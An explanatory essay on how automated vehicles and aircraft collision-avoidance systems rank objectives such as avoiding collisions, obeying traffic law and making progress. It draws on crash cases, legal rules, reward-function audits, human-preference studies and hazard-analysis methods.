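Collisions kill and injure people, while most other failures on the road cause only delay or discomfort. Gerdes and Thornton also give a practical reason to base the rule on collisions instead of harm. To avoid collisions, a car only has to find the objects around it and sort them into broad categories, but to minimise harm it would have to predict injuries, which depend on details its sensors may not pick up, such as a pedestrian's posture.

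They propose three rules in the style of the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The car should not hit a pedestrian or cyclist. It should not hit another vehicle, unless avoiding the vehicle would mean hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. It should not hit any other object, unless avoiding the object would mean hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle.

More detailed estimates of harm can also backfire. Gerdes and Thornton repeat an example from the transport researcher Noah Goodall, in which a car chooses to hit a motorcyclist with a helmet instead of one without, because the rider with the helmet is more likely to survive. Cars that did this routinely would discourage people from wearing helmets.

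However, some collisions are trivial, and some serious harms involve no collision. A car programmed never to touch a plastic bollard, even at walking pace, could delay an ambulance carrying a dying patient. Gerdes and Thornton concede that a minor injury to a pedestrian could cost society less than heavy property damage. A car that drives into deep floodwater may hit nothing, and in the 2023 Cruise crash the car dragged the pedestrian after the impact.

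They reply that unavoidable collisions should be very rare, and that society might accept some poor outcomes in return for cars that clearly put human life first. This is persuasive when the choice is between a person and property, but much weaker for the rule about other objects, which would keep the car from brushing the bollard. Engineers could rank avoiding light contact with objects below clearing the way for an ambulance. But the top priority would then be protecting people from serious harm, and the car would need at least a rough way to estimate that harm.

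### Expressing the priority as a strict ranking

With a weighted sum, enough progress can outweigh some risk of a collision. Gerdes and Thornton argue that it makes more sense to forbid collisions outright than to weight them a million times as heavily as a change of steering angle. Very large weights can also make the calculation unstable, so that the commands change rapidly or go to extremes. Gerdes and Thornton compare such a weight to the penalty in Pascal's wager, the argument that it is rational to believe in God because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving outweighs everything else.

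A strict ranking has the same weakness once the car works with probabilities. In the 60-metre example, it kept the car waiting at any collision risk above zero. Goodall (2014) observes in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act* that driving always carries some risk, and that automated cars will probably have to decide how much to allow. A constraint against hitting obstacles doesn't avoid the problem, because it still depends on a detection threshold.

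#### Risk thresholds

One solution is to ignore collision risks below a threshold, as Wongpiromsarn's risk-aware rulebooks allow, but small risks add up. A car that accepts a one-in-a-million chance of a collision at each of 1,000 decisions a day will have a collision about every 1,000 days, and a fleet of 4,000 such cars will have about four a day. To limit this to one collision per car every 100 years, the threshold for each decision would have to be about one in 37 million. A sensible threshold therefore has to be based on an acceptable collision rate per year or per kilometre.

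A threshold also leaves every risk below it unpenalized, so the car could accept a risk just under the limit to save a single second. Designers can prevent this by penalizing the remaining risk too, which means using a weighted sum below the threshold and a ranking above it.

#### Duties of care

Another solution is to rank the car's conduct instead of the outcome. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) bases this approach on the duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm others. A car that keeps a proper lookout and a reasonable speed and distance has met this duty, even though some chance of a collision remains. Gerdes co-wrote the paper, and Stanford HAI reports that the project, a collaboration with Ford, grew out of questions about the company's policy of always following the law.

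One approach puts maintaining the duty of care to every road user first, actively avoiding harm second, and obeying the traffic code third. The software implements these priorities using three boundaries around the car. The outermost marks the distance needed for a comfortable ride. The next marks the minimum distance that satisfies the duty of care, and the innermost, at or just beyond the bodywork, marks a collision.

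When the planner predicts a collision, it works through a list of options:

1. It looks for a path that avoids the collision, keeps the duty-of-care distance to everyone and obeys traffic law.
2. If there is none, it may come closer than that distance to the road user it is about to hit, but not to anyone else.
3. If that isn't enough, it may also break traffic law, provided it can return to legal driving or reach a safe state by the end of the manoeuvre.
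4. If a collision is still unavoidable, it brakes and steers as hard as it can to reduce the impact, without coming too close to anyone else.

Suppose a car is on a two-lane road with a double yellow line, and a pedestrian steps out in front of it, too close for it to stop. If the other lane is empty, the car crosses the line and goes round the pedestrian. If another vehicle is coming, the car stays in its lane, brakes fully and hits the pedestrian.

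The three rules from 2016 can give the opposite answer, because they rank hitting a pedestrian as worse than hitting another vehicle. The newer approach keeps uninvolved people out of the crash, and the software never has to compare the value of their lives with the pedestrian's. But the duty-of-care distance is larger than the distance needed to avoid a collision, so the car would hit the pedestrian even when it could swerve and miss both, if swerving meant passing the oncoming vehicle slightly too closely. That is hard to defend if the other driver would suffer only a fright. D'Amato and colleagues warn more generally that an overly cautious boundary can rule out workable escapes.

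Gerdes, in *How Duty of Care Defines Society's Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles*, argues that the duty of care already answers how safe is safe enough. It does give engineers a standard that courts have long applied to human drivers. But engineers still have to turn "reasonable" into metres and seconds, and Gerdes expects developers to do this somewhat differently. The distance they choose sets how much risk the vehicle tolerates, much as a threshold would.

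#### Traffic law as a constraint or a cost

Gerdes and Thornton recommend constraints for avoiding collisions and costs for traffic law and mobility. They reason that people already weigh traffic laws against other aims. Drivers slightly exceed speed limits, roll through stop signs and cross a double yellow line to pass a double-parked vehicle. Google's early self-driving cars had trouble at four-way stops because they waited for other cars to stop completely.

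By 2022 Gerdes and the Ford group had moved to a stricter position. D'Amato and colleagues would let the car break an explicit traffic rule only to avoid an imminent collision. The car may consider mobility where the law requires judgement. For example, if the law allows drivers to cross the centre line to avoid an obstruction, the car may count a double-parked van as an obstruction. It may not exceed a clear speed limit to keep up with traffic. They point out that there is no legal defence for routine speeding, and that law-abiding cars would give lawmakers a direct way to change how traffic behaves. They accept that this may slow the cars down, and want developers to raise unhelpful rules with regulators.

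Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) argue in *Ethics of automated vehicles* that strictly following traffic rules is not always safest. They consider when a car might need to speed or mount the pavement to reduce risk, and conclude that neither current rules nor new ones written for automated cars would be enough. They want government bodies, with input from citizens, to define "ethical goal functions" that score how well the car's behaviour serves society's aims.

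For everyday driving, the stricter position is better, because companies have a commercial interest in faster trips and shouldn't choose which laws to bend. Reed's proposal is more useful in unusual situations where breaking a rule would lower the risk before a collision is imminent. It would also bring back trade-offs between objectives, although a public body would set them.

Most conflicts are less dramatic than the hardest cases in either proposal. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have neglected routine choices such as overtaking a cyclist. A rule that puts avoiding collisions first gives little help with these choices if every option is very unlikely to cause one. The car still has to weigh the cyclist's comfort against the delay to everyone behind.

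### Knowing which action avoids the collision

In many emergencies the right action is clear. If a person is standing in the lane, for example, the car should brake. An automated car can watch every direction at once and react quickly, so it should often judge these situations better than a human driver.

A crash on 3 June 2022 shows how putting collision avoidance first can fail. A driverless Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic at an intersection without a protected turn signal. An oncoming vehicle was travelling at about 40 mph (64 km/h) in a lane for buses and right turns with a 25 mph (40 km/h) limit. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the software predicted that the vehicle would turn right, directly into the car's path. A safety feature called the reflexive planner braked hard to avoid a front-end collision. The oncoming vehicle then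 left the turn lane, went straight and hit the right rear of the stopped car.

Cruise wrote that the software had to decide between two risks and chose the one with the least potential for a serious collision. A rule that put avoiding collisions first could not settle this choice, because braking and continuing could each lead to a collision.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that braking causes a crash only if the other vehicle goes straight, and carrying on causes one only if it turns. To minimise the chance of a collision, the car should brake when a turn is more than 50% likely. Now suppose a front-end collision does 10 units of harm and a hit on the rear corner does 3. If p is the probability of a turn, braking does less expected harm when

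10p > 3(1 − p)

or when p is above 23%. At 30%, the car should brake to minimise harm, although braking has a 70% chance of causing a collision and carrying on has only a 30% chance. Cruise did not publish the probabilities its software used, but its description suggests that the severity of the crash mattered.

An advocate of strict priority can reply that the prediction was wrong and the ranking was sound. The remedy supports this. Cruise stopped its cars from making such turns and reduced the area where they drove, then installed software with better predictions on 6 July. It concluded that the new version would have taken a different path and avoided the crash. Like Uber's simulation after Tempe, that conclusion covers a case the engineers already knew about.

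Better prediction makes such mistakes rarer but cannot eliminate them, since the other driver may not have decided what to do yet. The crash was the only one of its kind in more than 123,560 driverless left turns. The police considered the speeding driver most at fault, and Cruise filed the recall of 80 vehicles after NHTSA suggested it. A single crash gives only a rough idea of the true rate, but one in that many turns suggests that the software usually had enough information to turn safely.

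### Staying usable

A car that always puts avoiding collisions first may brake for hazards that aren't there or end up in deadlock. Defenders of this priority can answer that these problems are rare, or that safety is worth the delay. But the designers of a collision-avoidance system for US fighter jets made avoiding collisions their lowest priority.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over an aircraft that is about to fly into the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how it saved an F-16 student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. The student passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, called three times for the student to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered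 the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Such crashes used to cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024), a page from DVIDS, the US military's media service. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, credited it with saving 11 pilots and 10 aircraft after it entered service in 2014. That count dates from around 2020, when the National Commission on Military Aviation Safety published its final report, so the total may now be higher.

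#### Why avoiding the ground comes last

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, list the system's three design principles in order: do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, do not impede the mission, and avoid hitting the ground. The abstract of *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft.

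In *Automatic Aircraft Collision Avoidance Algorithm Design for Fighter Aircraft*, Turner, Lehmann and colleagues (2012) explain the same order of priorities for Auto ACAS, a related system that prevents collisions between aircraft. They argue that partial protection that pilots will use is better than complete protection they will reject. Combat training rules typically keep aircraft at least 500 feet (150 metres) apart. Auto ACAS intervenes late enough that aircraft can pass closer than this, but early enough to prevent a collision.

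F-16 pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, and they may do so if it interferes too often, which would leave them unprotected. Its designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crash that had happened before. Suppose a more cautious version would prevent all of them, but one pilot in ten found it annoying enough to switch off. If those pilots were as likely to crash as the others, the cautious version would prevent only 90%.

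To find out how late the system could intervene, test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up at the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which helped the engineers identify attempts in which a pilot had pulled up earlier or later than intended. From the results, they defined a "nuisance budget", the time between when pilots would accept an automatic recovery and the last moment when a recovery could still clear the ground. Lyons and colleagues later interviewed 15 test pilots and found that avoiding false alarms was the main reason they trusted the system. This is a small group of specialists, but the finding fits the designers' reasoning.

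The system's top priority, doing no harm, also limits when it may act. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which introduces an open-source version for other aircraft, explains that the system turns itself off if it can't confirm the aircraft's attitude, because it might otherwise fly the aircraft into the ground. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) still treats doing no harm and avoiding nuisance as essential to a complete design.

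#### Does the argument apply to cars?

Auto GCAS is good evidence that a component can save more lives by putting collision avoidance last among its priorities, at least when the operator can turn it off. Its designers chose this order partly because they expected it to prevent more deaths in practice. The order therefore does not show that they valued the mission above the pilot's life, and the purpose of the whole system can still be safety.

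The argument is weaker for driverless cars. They have no driver to switch off an irritating safety feature, and pedestrians haven't agreed to partial protection as a fighter pilot might have. A car can also often stop when the right action is unclear, whereas an aircraft has to keep flying, so a safety system that doesn't intervene leaves the pilot in control.

Still, unnecessary caution creates risks on the road. Reed and colleagues cite a study by Goodall in which automated vehicles were 4.8 times as likely as human-driven ones to be struck from behind. Goodall suggested that where and when the automated vehicles stopped at intersections probably contributed. A collision objective that includes being hit from behind would account for some of this risk, but not for the risk to passengers who give up on a slow service and go back to driving themselves, which may be more dangerous.

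### When a person overrides the machine

Asimov's robots had to obey human orders unless this would harm a human, but automated vehicles often put human authority above everything else, including avoiding collisions. Gerdes and Thornton note that every autonomous vehicle they knew of had an emergency switch, or "big red button", that returned control to the driver. They question whether a car should hand over control when it predicts a crash, since the driver may have been doing something else and may not have time to understand the situation. However, the driver may recognise something that the sensors have misread.

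Aviation has the same dispute. The Dutch aerospace centre NLR reports that engineers see no reason why airliners couldn't carry a system like Auto GCAS, but that pilots insist on having final authority.

#### Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were on a collision course at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which coordinates with the system in the other aircraft to tell one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller told the passenger jet to descend. Seconds later, its TCAS told the crew to climb, while the cargo plane's TCAS told that crew to descend. The passenger jet's crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

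One crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS, and the controller did not know which instructions TCAS had issued. If both crews had followed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed while the other descended. German investigators found that the international rules on using the system were incomplete and partly contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets aviation standards, later clarified that pilots must follow TCAS even when a controller's instruction conflicts with it.

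This supports giving the machine priority in one narrow task, where it has more recent information and coordinates both aircraft. It also shows that everyone involved has to use the same ranking, because a good instruction to descend became dangerous when the other crew ignored the matching instruction to climb.

#### Katy, Texas

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 in Katy, near Houston, drove straight through the intersection at the end of its street and crashed into a house, killing a woman inside. The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), software that steers, accelerates and brakes but leaves the driver responsible. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary account, found that the driver had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph (113 km/h) where the limit was 30 mph (48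 km/h).

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Tesla's head of AI put the speed at 73 mph and said the driver kept pressing the accelerator after the crash. The driver told police he had passed out. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* adds that investigators found phone searches including "Tesla FSD too timid", and that prosecutors charged him with manslaughter. The woman's family is suing him and Tesla.

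Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) reasonably attributes the car's speed to the driver, but the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. The crash also raises the question of whether a car should give the accelerator pedal priority over its software, as this one did, even when that means driving into a house.

There are good reasons to let the accelerator pedal override collision avoidance. Sensors can detect a wall that isn't there, and a driver might need full power to get off a railway crossing. But if the driver in Katy really was unconscious, nobody chose to accelerate. A driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake hasn't chosen to accelerate either.

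A narrower override could deal with such cases. At 73 mph, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 76 metres to stop. A driver that close to the end of the street would have to brake hard even to take a right-angle turn, so the software would not have to predict where the driver wanted to go. It would still need reliable evidence that the road ended. An override restricted to such extreme cases would rarely interfere with drivers and could prevent some of the worst crashes.

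### Laws that rank lives, property and traffic rules

American law sets some priorities, though most are not in a single list. D'Amato and colleagues point to the Uniform Vehicle Code, a model for state traffic laws, which requires drivers to take due care to avoid pedestrians whatever its other provisions allow. Courts also recognise a necessity defence for breaking a law to prevent a greater harm. In a California case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, a judge wrote that nobody should have to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code".

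Under Florida's standard jury instructions, the necessity defence applies only if the danger was real and imminent, the defendant didn't cause it intentionally, there was no other reasonable way to avoid it, and the harm avoided outweighs the harm done. Crossing an empty lane to miss a pedestrian would probably qualify, but swerving into a lane the car can't see might be negligent. These rules vary between states, and a judge or jury applies them after the event, so an engineer can't simply copy them into a planner. *Killing by Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Doctrine of Necessity* (Santoni de Sio, 2017) also draws on this body of law for principles on programming cars for unavoidable accidents.

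Germany has a more explicit ranking. Since 2021, its Road Traffic Act has required driverless vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the vehicle can't avoid harming at least one legally protected interest, the system must consider the importance of each, with human life as the highest priority. If every option endangers human life, the system may not weigh people by personal characteristics.

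The German law also limits what a human supervisor can make a vehicle do. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking traffic law, it must put itself into a minimal risk condition and suggest a manoeuvre to a remote supervisor, who can approve it. But the vehicle must refuse any manoeuvre from the supervisor that would endanger people. This rule protects people only if the vehicle recognises the danger. It might not have helped with the school bus in Austin, because the Waymo car needed its remote assistant to identify the bus.

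The German ranking leaves several choices open. The Act does not specify whether a car may endanger one person to save two, because its rule on personal characteristics does not cover the number of people. It puts life above property but gives no way to compare a serious injury with a small chance of death. Under a strict reading, a car would have to break one person's leg to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk of killing someone else. Avoiding that result requires a risk threshold, which the Act leaves to manufacturers and regulators.

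## Checking an objective on paper before deployment

Engineers can find many faults in an objective before testing it in a simulator or a car. They can calculate how it scores a crash, ask people whether they agree with its rankings, look for conflicting rules, and trace how a sensible command could cause harm. These checks cost little compared with road testing, but researchers often skip them.

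### An audit of published rewards

Knox and colleagues audited the reward functions in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for automated driving. They took every such paper they could find from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus several from respected venues that focus on driving. They chose ten for closer study and wrote to the researchers for missing details. The table lists their eight checks. Failing any of the first five means the reward function has a fault, and failing any of the last three is a warning.

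| Check | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for driving habits instead of outcomes | 13 of 19 clearly had such rewards, 2 more arguably |
| Preference order | A certain crash scores higher than staying parked | 7 of 9 failed |
| Indifference point | Driving scores well despite an unacceptable crash rate | 9 of 9 failed |
| Loopholes | Bad learned behaviour that the reward encourages | No blatant cases, one subtle one |
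| Missing objectives | Outcomes that matter but do not affect the score | 10 of 10 failed |
| Redundant objectives | Two terms that count the same outcome | No count given |
| Trial and error | Designers adjusted the reward until the driving looked right | 8 of 8 who described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the learning problem | 9 of 10 |

Reward shaping means adding rewards that guide a learner towards good behaviour. One paper penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. In one safe form of shaping, designers assign a value to each position and reward the change in value at every step. If all trips end at the same value, these rewards add up to the same total whatever the route, so they cannot change which route is best. Eight of the ten papers in the closer study used shaping, and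 none of them discussed a guarantee that it would leave the best behaviour unchanged.

The preference check compares a car that stays parked with one that drives half its route and then crashes. A reward fails if it scores the crashing car higher. The reward in CARLA's original paper fails because it puts almost no weight on collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, the crashing car earns 500 points for distance and 3 for gaining speed, then loses 2 for leaving its lane and 0.00002 for the collision. It finishes with about 501 points, while the parked car has none. One of the seven failures was a reward for a racing game, which Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge by road-safety standards.

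The same kind of comparison can expose a bad measure of progress. Suppose a taxi earns reward for the share of each route it completes. A taxi that always drops passengers off halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, although most passengers would much prefer the second.

### The indifference point

A reward that ranks a parked car above a certain crash may still accept far too many crashes. To measure this, Knox and colleagues calculate the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score. If G is the total reward for a trip and p is the share of trips that succeed, this happens when

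G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

For every crash there are p/(1 − p) successful trips, plus the half-trip that ended in the crash. The distance driven per crash is therefore

(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

One of the two rewards that passed the preference check was for a car crossing an intersection. It deducted 0.01 points every fifth of a second and 10 for a collision, and added 1 for reaching the other side. A four-second crossing scores 0.8, a crash halfway across scores −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second time limit scores −1. Driving and waiting have the same expected score when the probability of crossing safely is 9.1/10.9, or 83.5%, which is about five successful crossings per crash. The crossing is about 20 metres long, so driving scores better than waiting if the car averages more than 0.11 km per crash.

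The other reward that passed, for driving through crowds, has an indifference point of 1.02 km per crash. (The paper's appendix gives the score for a crash as −515.71, but the final result matches the correct value of about −2,342.)

All nine rewards would allow far more crashes than human drivers have. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017), American drivers aged 16 and 17 had 1,432 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles in 2014 and 2015, or one every 112,000 km. Drivers aged 50 to 59 had 315, or one every 511,000 km, and those in their sixties had 241. Knox and colleagues estimate the rate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old by multiplying the teenage rate by 37, which gives about one crash every 3,000 km. They write that even the most cautious reward would allow 2,000 times as many crashes as the drunk teenager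 has, though the published rates give a ratio closer to 3,000.

The comparison is rough because police reports miss many minor collisions and an intersection is more dangerous per kilometre than an average road. The result also depends on how the reward scores a car that doesn't drive. If waiting at the intersection scored 0 instead of −1, the indifference point would rise from 0.11 to 0.26 km. These effects are far too small to account for a gap of several thousand times. The collision penalty in the intersection reward would have to rise from 10 to about 10 million for the indifference point to match a sober teenager's distance per collision.

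Such a large penalty could teach an untrained policy never to move. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest that training can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or with a small collision penalty that grows to its true value as the car improves. They also suggest expressing every objective in money, so that designers don't have to invent exchange rates between them. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million, which puts a one-in-a-million risk of killing someone at $11.60. If a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, a car using these values would take that risk to save 35 minutes. The person at risk may be a pedestrian who gains nothing from the faster trip, and a single total doesn't show who bears the risk and who benefits.

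The audit covered only research papers, so it shows how easily a dangerous reward can get through peer review but not how common such rewards are in commercial vehicles.

### Comparing rankings with human judgement

Few people would choose a certain crash over staying parked, so that check needs no survey. For less obvious choices, researchers show people two ways of driving through the same scene and ask which is better. They then test whether the objective ranks the two in the same order.

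*The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) is the largest study of a rulebook. The researchers built 92 simulated traffic scenes, with several ways of driving through each. Sixty-five people with at least 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America compared 1,682 pairs of videos and picked the more reasonable driving in each. Different people judged the same pairs, giving 40,560 judgements in total. Experts had written and ranked 14 rules without seeing any of this data.

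The rulebook ranked all but 118 of the pairs and matched the crowd's overall preference on 78.9% of those it ranked. The typical participant agreed with that preference 84.1% of the time, so perfect agreement is not a realistic target. A random forest, a machine-learning model trained on the same 14 violation scores, reached 82.3%. When the researchers added a simple learned model to decide the pairs the rulebook couldn't rank, the combination matched the crowd on 87% of the pairs where people agreed most, but on only 57% of those where they were most divided.

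An average agreement rate can hide a serious mistake. In one scene, the car hit either a pedestrian or another vehicle, and 29 of 34 people judged hitting the vehicle more reasonable. The rulebook produced the same result because it ranks avoiding pedestrian collisions first. The random forest had a higher overall score, but its output in this scene was to hit the pedestrian.

The crowd also found faults in the rulebook. In one scene, the car could either pass much too close to a vehicle on its right or drift slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook rated the close pass as better because it ranked staying on the correct side above keeping clear of the vehicle, but all 14 people who saw the scene disagreed. This is good evidence for tolerances like those in risk-aware rulebooks. In another scene, the rule about keeping clear of pedestrians on the pavement made the car change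 lanes when nobody thought it necessary. The comparisons also showed that the rulebook needed a rule about yielding to people on a crosswalk.

The study covered sunny weather on two small maps, without cyclists or traffic lights. The videos did not always show clearly whether a collision had occurred, and they are a poor way to judge speed or comfort.

#### Newer tests of driving scores

Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DriveCritic*, tested EPDMS, a score many researchers use to compare driving software. It multiplies penalties for serious faults, such as collisions and running red lights, by a weighted average of progress, lane keeping, comfort and similar objectives. The lane-keeping score drops to zero if the car stays more than half a metre off centre for over two seconds, even to pass a stopped vehicle. Recorded human drivers averaged only 0.87 out of 1 on lane keeping.

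On 1,166 pairs of trajectories, EPDMS matched human preference 41.4% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Song and colleagues had picked scenes where they expected it to fail, so this figure doesn't measure its error rate in ordinary driving. They also trained a model that takes camera images and a map as input, and it matched human preference 76.0% of the time. But each pair contained one trajectory from a human driver, and the annotator preferred that one in 912 cases, so always picking the human trajectory would have scored 78.2%. The model's input didn't identify the human trajectory, but the model may have learned to recognise human driving more than to judge trade-offs. The result also depends heavily on one person's view, because one of the researchers labelled all the test pairs.

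Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DriveJudge*, used a model to decide which rules apply in a scene and fixed formulas to do the scoring. They removed unclear cases from Song's test set, leaving 862 pairs. On these, EPDMS agreed with human preference 56.5% of the time, Song's model 76.3% and the new method 82.8%. The team also had people label 33,577 two-second driving clips as reasonable or unreasonable. On a test set of 1,083 clips, the new method had a 79% chance of scoring a reasonable clip above an unreasonable one, compared with 58% for EPDMS.

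This design keeps the measurements exact and uses context to choose which of them count. But the model can switch off any of its seven rules, including the one against collisions. If it switched that rule off by mistake, the score would leave out the most important objective, so engineers would do better to keep the collision rule permanently on.

Researchers have also proposed a general measure of agreement for rewards, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025). *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives it as

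(P − Q)/√((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

Here P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X counts pairs that only the reward scores as equal, and Y counts pairs that only the person does. The result runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. If P is 7, Q is 2, X is 1 and Y is 0, the result is 0.53. Every pair has the same weight, so a reward that matches people on 99 pairs about comfort but ranks a fatal crash above a short delay scores 0.98. Engineers should therefore report results for pairs that involve serious harm separately.

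People's answers may also depend on how well they think the car drives. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), participants compared a car that waited behind a slow vehicle with one that legally overtook it. Someone who prefers waiting may put safety far above time, or may doubt that the car can get back into its lane. If engineers mistake that doubt for a strong preference for safety, they will give speed too little weight in a car that overtakes well.

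### Logical checks on a set of rules

Engineers can find some faults by reasoning about the rules themselves, without a survey. They can start by checking whether the car can meet all the rules at once. *Safety of the Intended Driving Behavior Using Rulebooks* (Collin, Bilka and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car with three rules, in descending order of priority: keep clear of objects, stay in the lane, and reach the destination in zero time. The car can never meet the last rule, but the rule's violation score still favours faster trips.

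When the car comes up behind a parked vehicle in a wide lane, the best option under these rules is to steer past it. If the lane is too narrow to pass without breaking one of the top two rules, the best option is to stop behind the parked vehicle forever. A designer can find this problem without a simulator by adding up the widths. Suppose the lane is 3.5 metres wide, the parked vehicle takes up 1 metre of it, the car is 1.9 metres wide, and the required gap is 0.7 metres. These widths add up to 3.6 metres, so the car can't pass within its lane. Collin and colleagues suggest letting the required gap shrink at low speed. With a gap of 0.5 metres, the total falls to 3.4 metres and the car can pass slowly.

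For larger sets of rules, engineers can use a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying every condition or proves that none exist. The result covers only the situations the engineers have described. If their model of the road has no parked vehicles, the solver will find the three rules compatible.

Engineers can also check whether each rule ever affects a decision by removing it and searching for a case in which the best trajectory changes. If there is none, the rule never binds. For example, a speed limit of 50 km/h has no effect on a shuttle that can't exceed 40. A comfort rule at the bottom of a strict ranking may also have almost no effect, because two trajectories rarely tie exactly on every higher rule. A rule that never binds can be harmless, but it may mislead a regulator who assumes that it protects someone.

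The last check is for missing priorities. A set of n rules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the 14 rules in Helou and colleagues' study have 91. The experts left four of these pairs unranked, including clearance from vehicles on the left and on the right. That pair accounted for most of the 118 comparisons the rulebook left undecided, because a car between two vehicles often has to move closer to one to get away from the other. With 200 rules there are 19,900 pairs, too many to review by hand. A missing priority matters only if the two rules can conflict, so engineers should look first at pairs that can.

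A ranking can also contain a loop. If one team puts A above B, another puts B above C, and a third puts C above A, a rulebook treats all three as equal, even though no team wanted that. Software can find such loops almost instantly.

### Tracing a command to the harm it could cause

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from the harm, whereas logical checks take the rules as given. It is based on the idea that accidents can happen when every part works as designed but the parts interact badly. The following example applies the method's four steps to a planner's command to move off and clear the way for another vehicle.

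Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here, one loss is an injury to a child, and the hazard is that the car moves while children may be crossing. Another is the death of a patient in a delayed ambulance, and the hazard is that the car blocks the ambulance.

Next they draw the control structure, which shows what each part of the system controls and what information it uses. The planner sends the command to the steering, throttle and brakes. Perception reports the type of vehicle nearby, its lights and any people on the road, while prediction estimates whether the car is in that vehicle's way. A remote assistant may also answer questions or approve the move.

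The third step is to ask how the command could be unsafe. STPA uses the same four categories for every command.

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The planner does not give it | The car stays in front of an ambulance that has no other way through |
| The planner gives it in the wrong situation | The car moves off while a school bus has its red lights flashing |
| The planner gives it too early or too late | The car moves as the lights go out, before the last child has left the road |
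| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | The car makes room for the bus, then carries on past its stop arm |

Finally, the analysts ask why the planner might give the unsafe command. For the school bus, the perception system might misclassify it as a city bus, or the remote assistant might give a wrong answer. Alternatively, the prediction might wrongly show the car in the bus's way, and the planner might rank clearing the way above staying stopped. That last combination caused Waymo's school-bus recall. The analysis leads to a rule that the car must not move off to clear the way while a school bus has its signals on, whatever the prediction. Engineers could have written that rule without knowing that a later software release would change the predictions.

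This fault is easy to find after the recall. An analyst who thought only of ambulances and fire engines when filling in the table would have missed it, because STPA supplies the categories but the analyst has to think of the situations. STPA can also expose a conflict between rules without resolving it. If an ambulance comes up behind a car that is waiting for a school bus, one rule from the table requires the car to move and another requires it to stay, and someone still has to decide which takes priority.

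### What standards and approval rules require

The international standard ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, deals with harm from a system that has not malfunctioned. A provisional version appeared in 2019 and the full standard in 2022. Engineers first specify what the system should do, then identify hazards, change the design where necessary, and test it in known and unknown scenarios. This process gives developers a way to find a dangerous priority, but the standard does not rank driving objectives.

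Collin and colleagues, who worked for a joint venture of Hyundai and Aptiv, propose using a rulebook as this specification for the planner. A rulebook can rank trajectories in any scene, including those its designers never imagined, so no one has to write down the correct behaviour for every scene, which would be impossible. Engineers can also use it to tell whether the specification is wrong, because the highest-ranked trajectory is bad, or the software is at fault, because that trajectory is good but the car does something else. During testing, frequent small violations of the clearance rule could warn engineers of a problem long before a crash.

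The proposal is sound, but the example shows that its usefulness depends heavily on the pass mark. Collin and colleagues suggest that a trajectory might pass if it obeys the top two rules. In the narrow lane, the car that stops forever obeys both, so it would pass. A better test would also require the car to reach its destination within some time limit or ask for help. The specification also assumes perfect information about the road, and Collin and colleagues accept that it can't demonstrate safety by itself.

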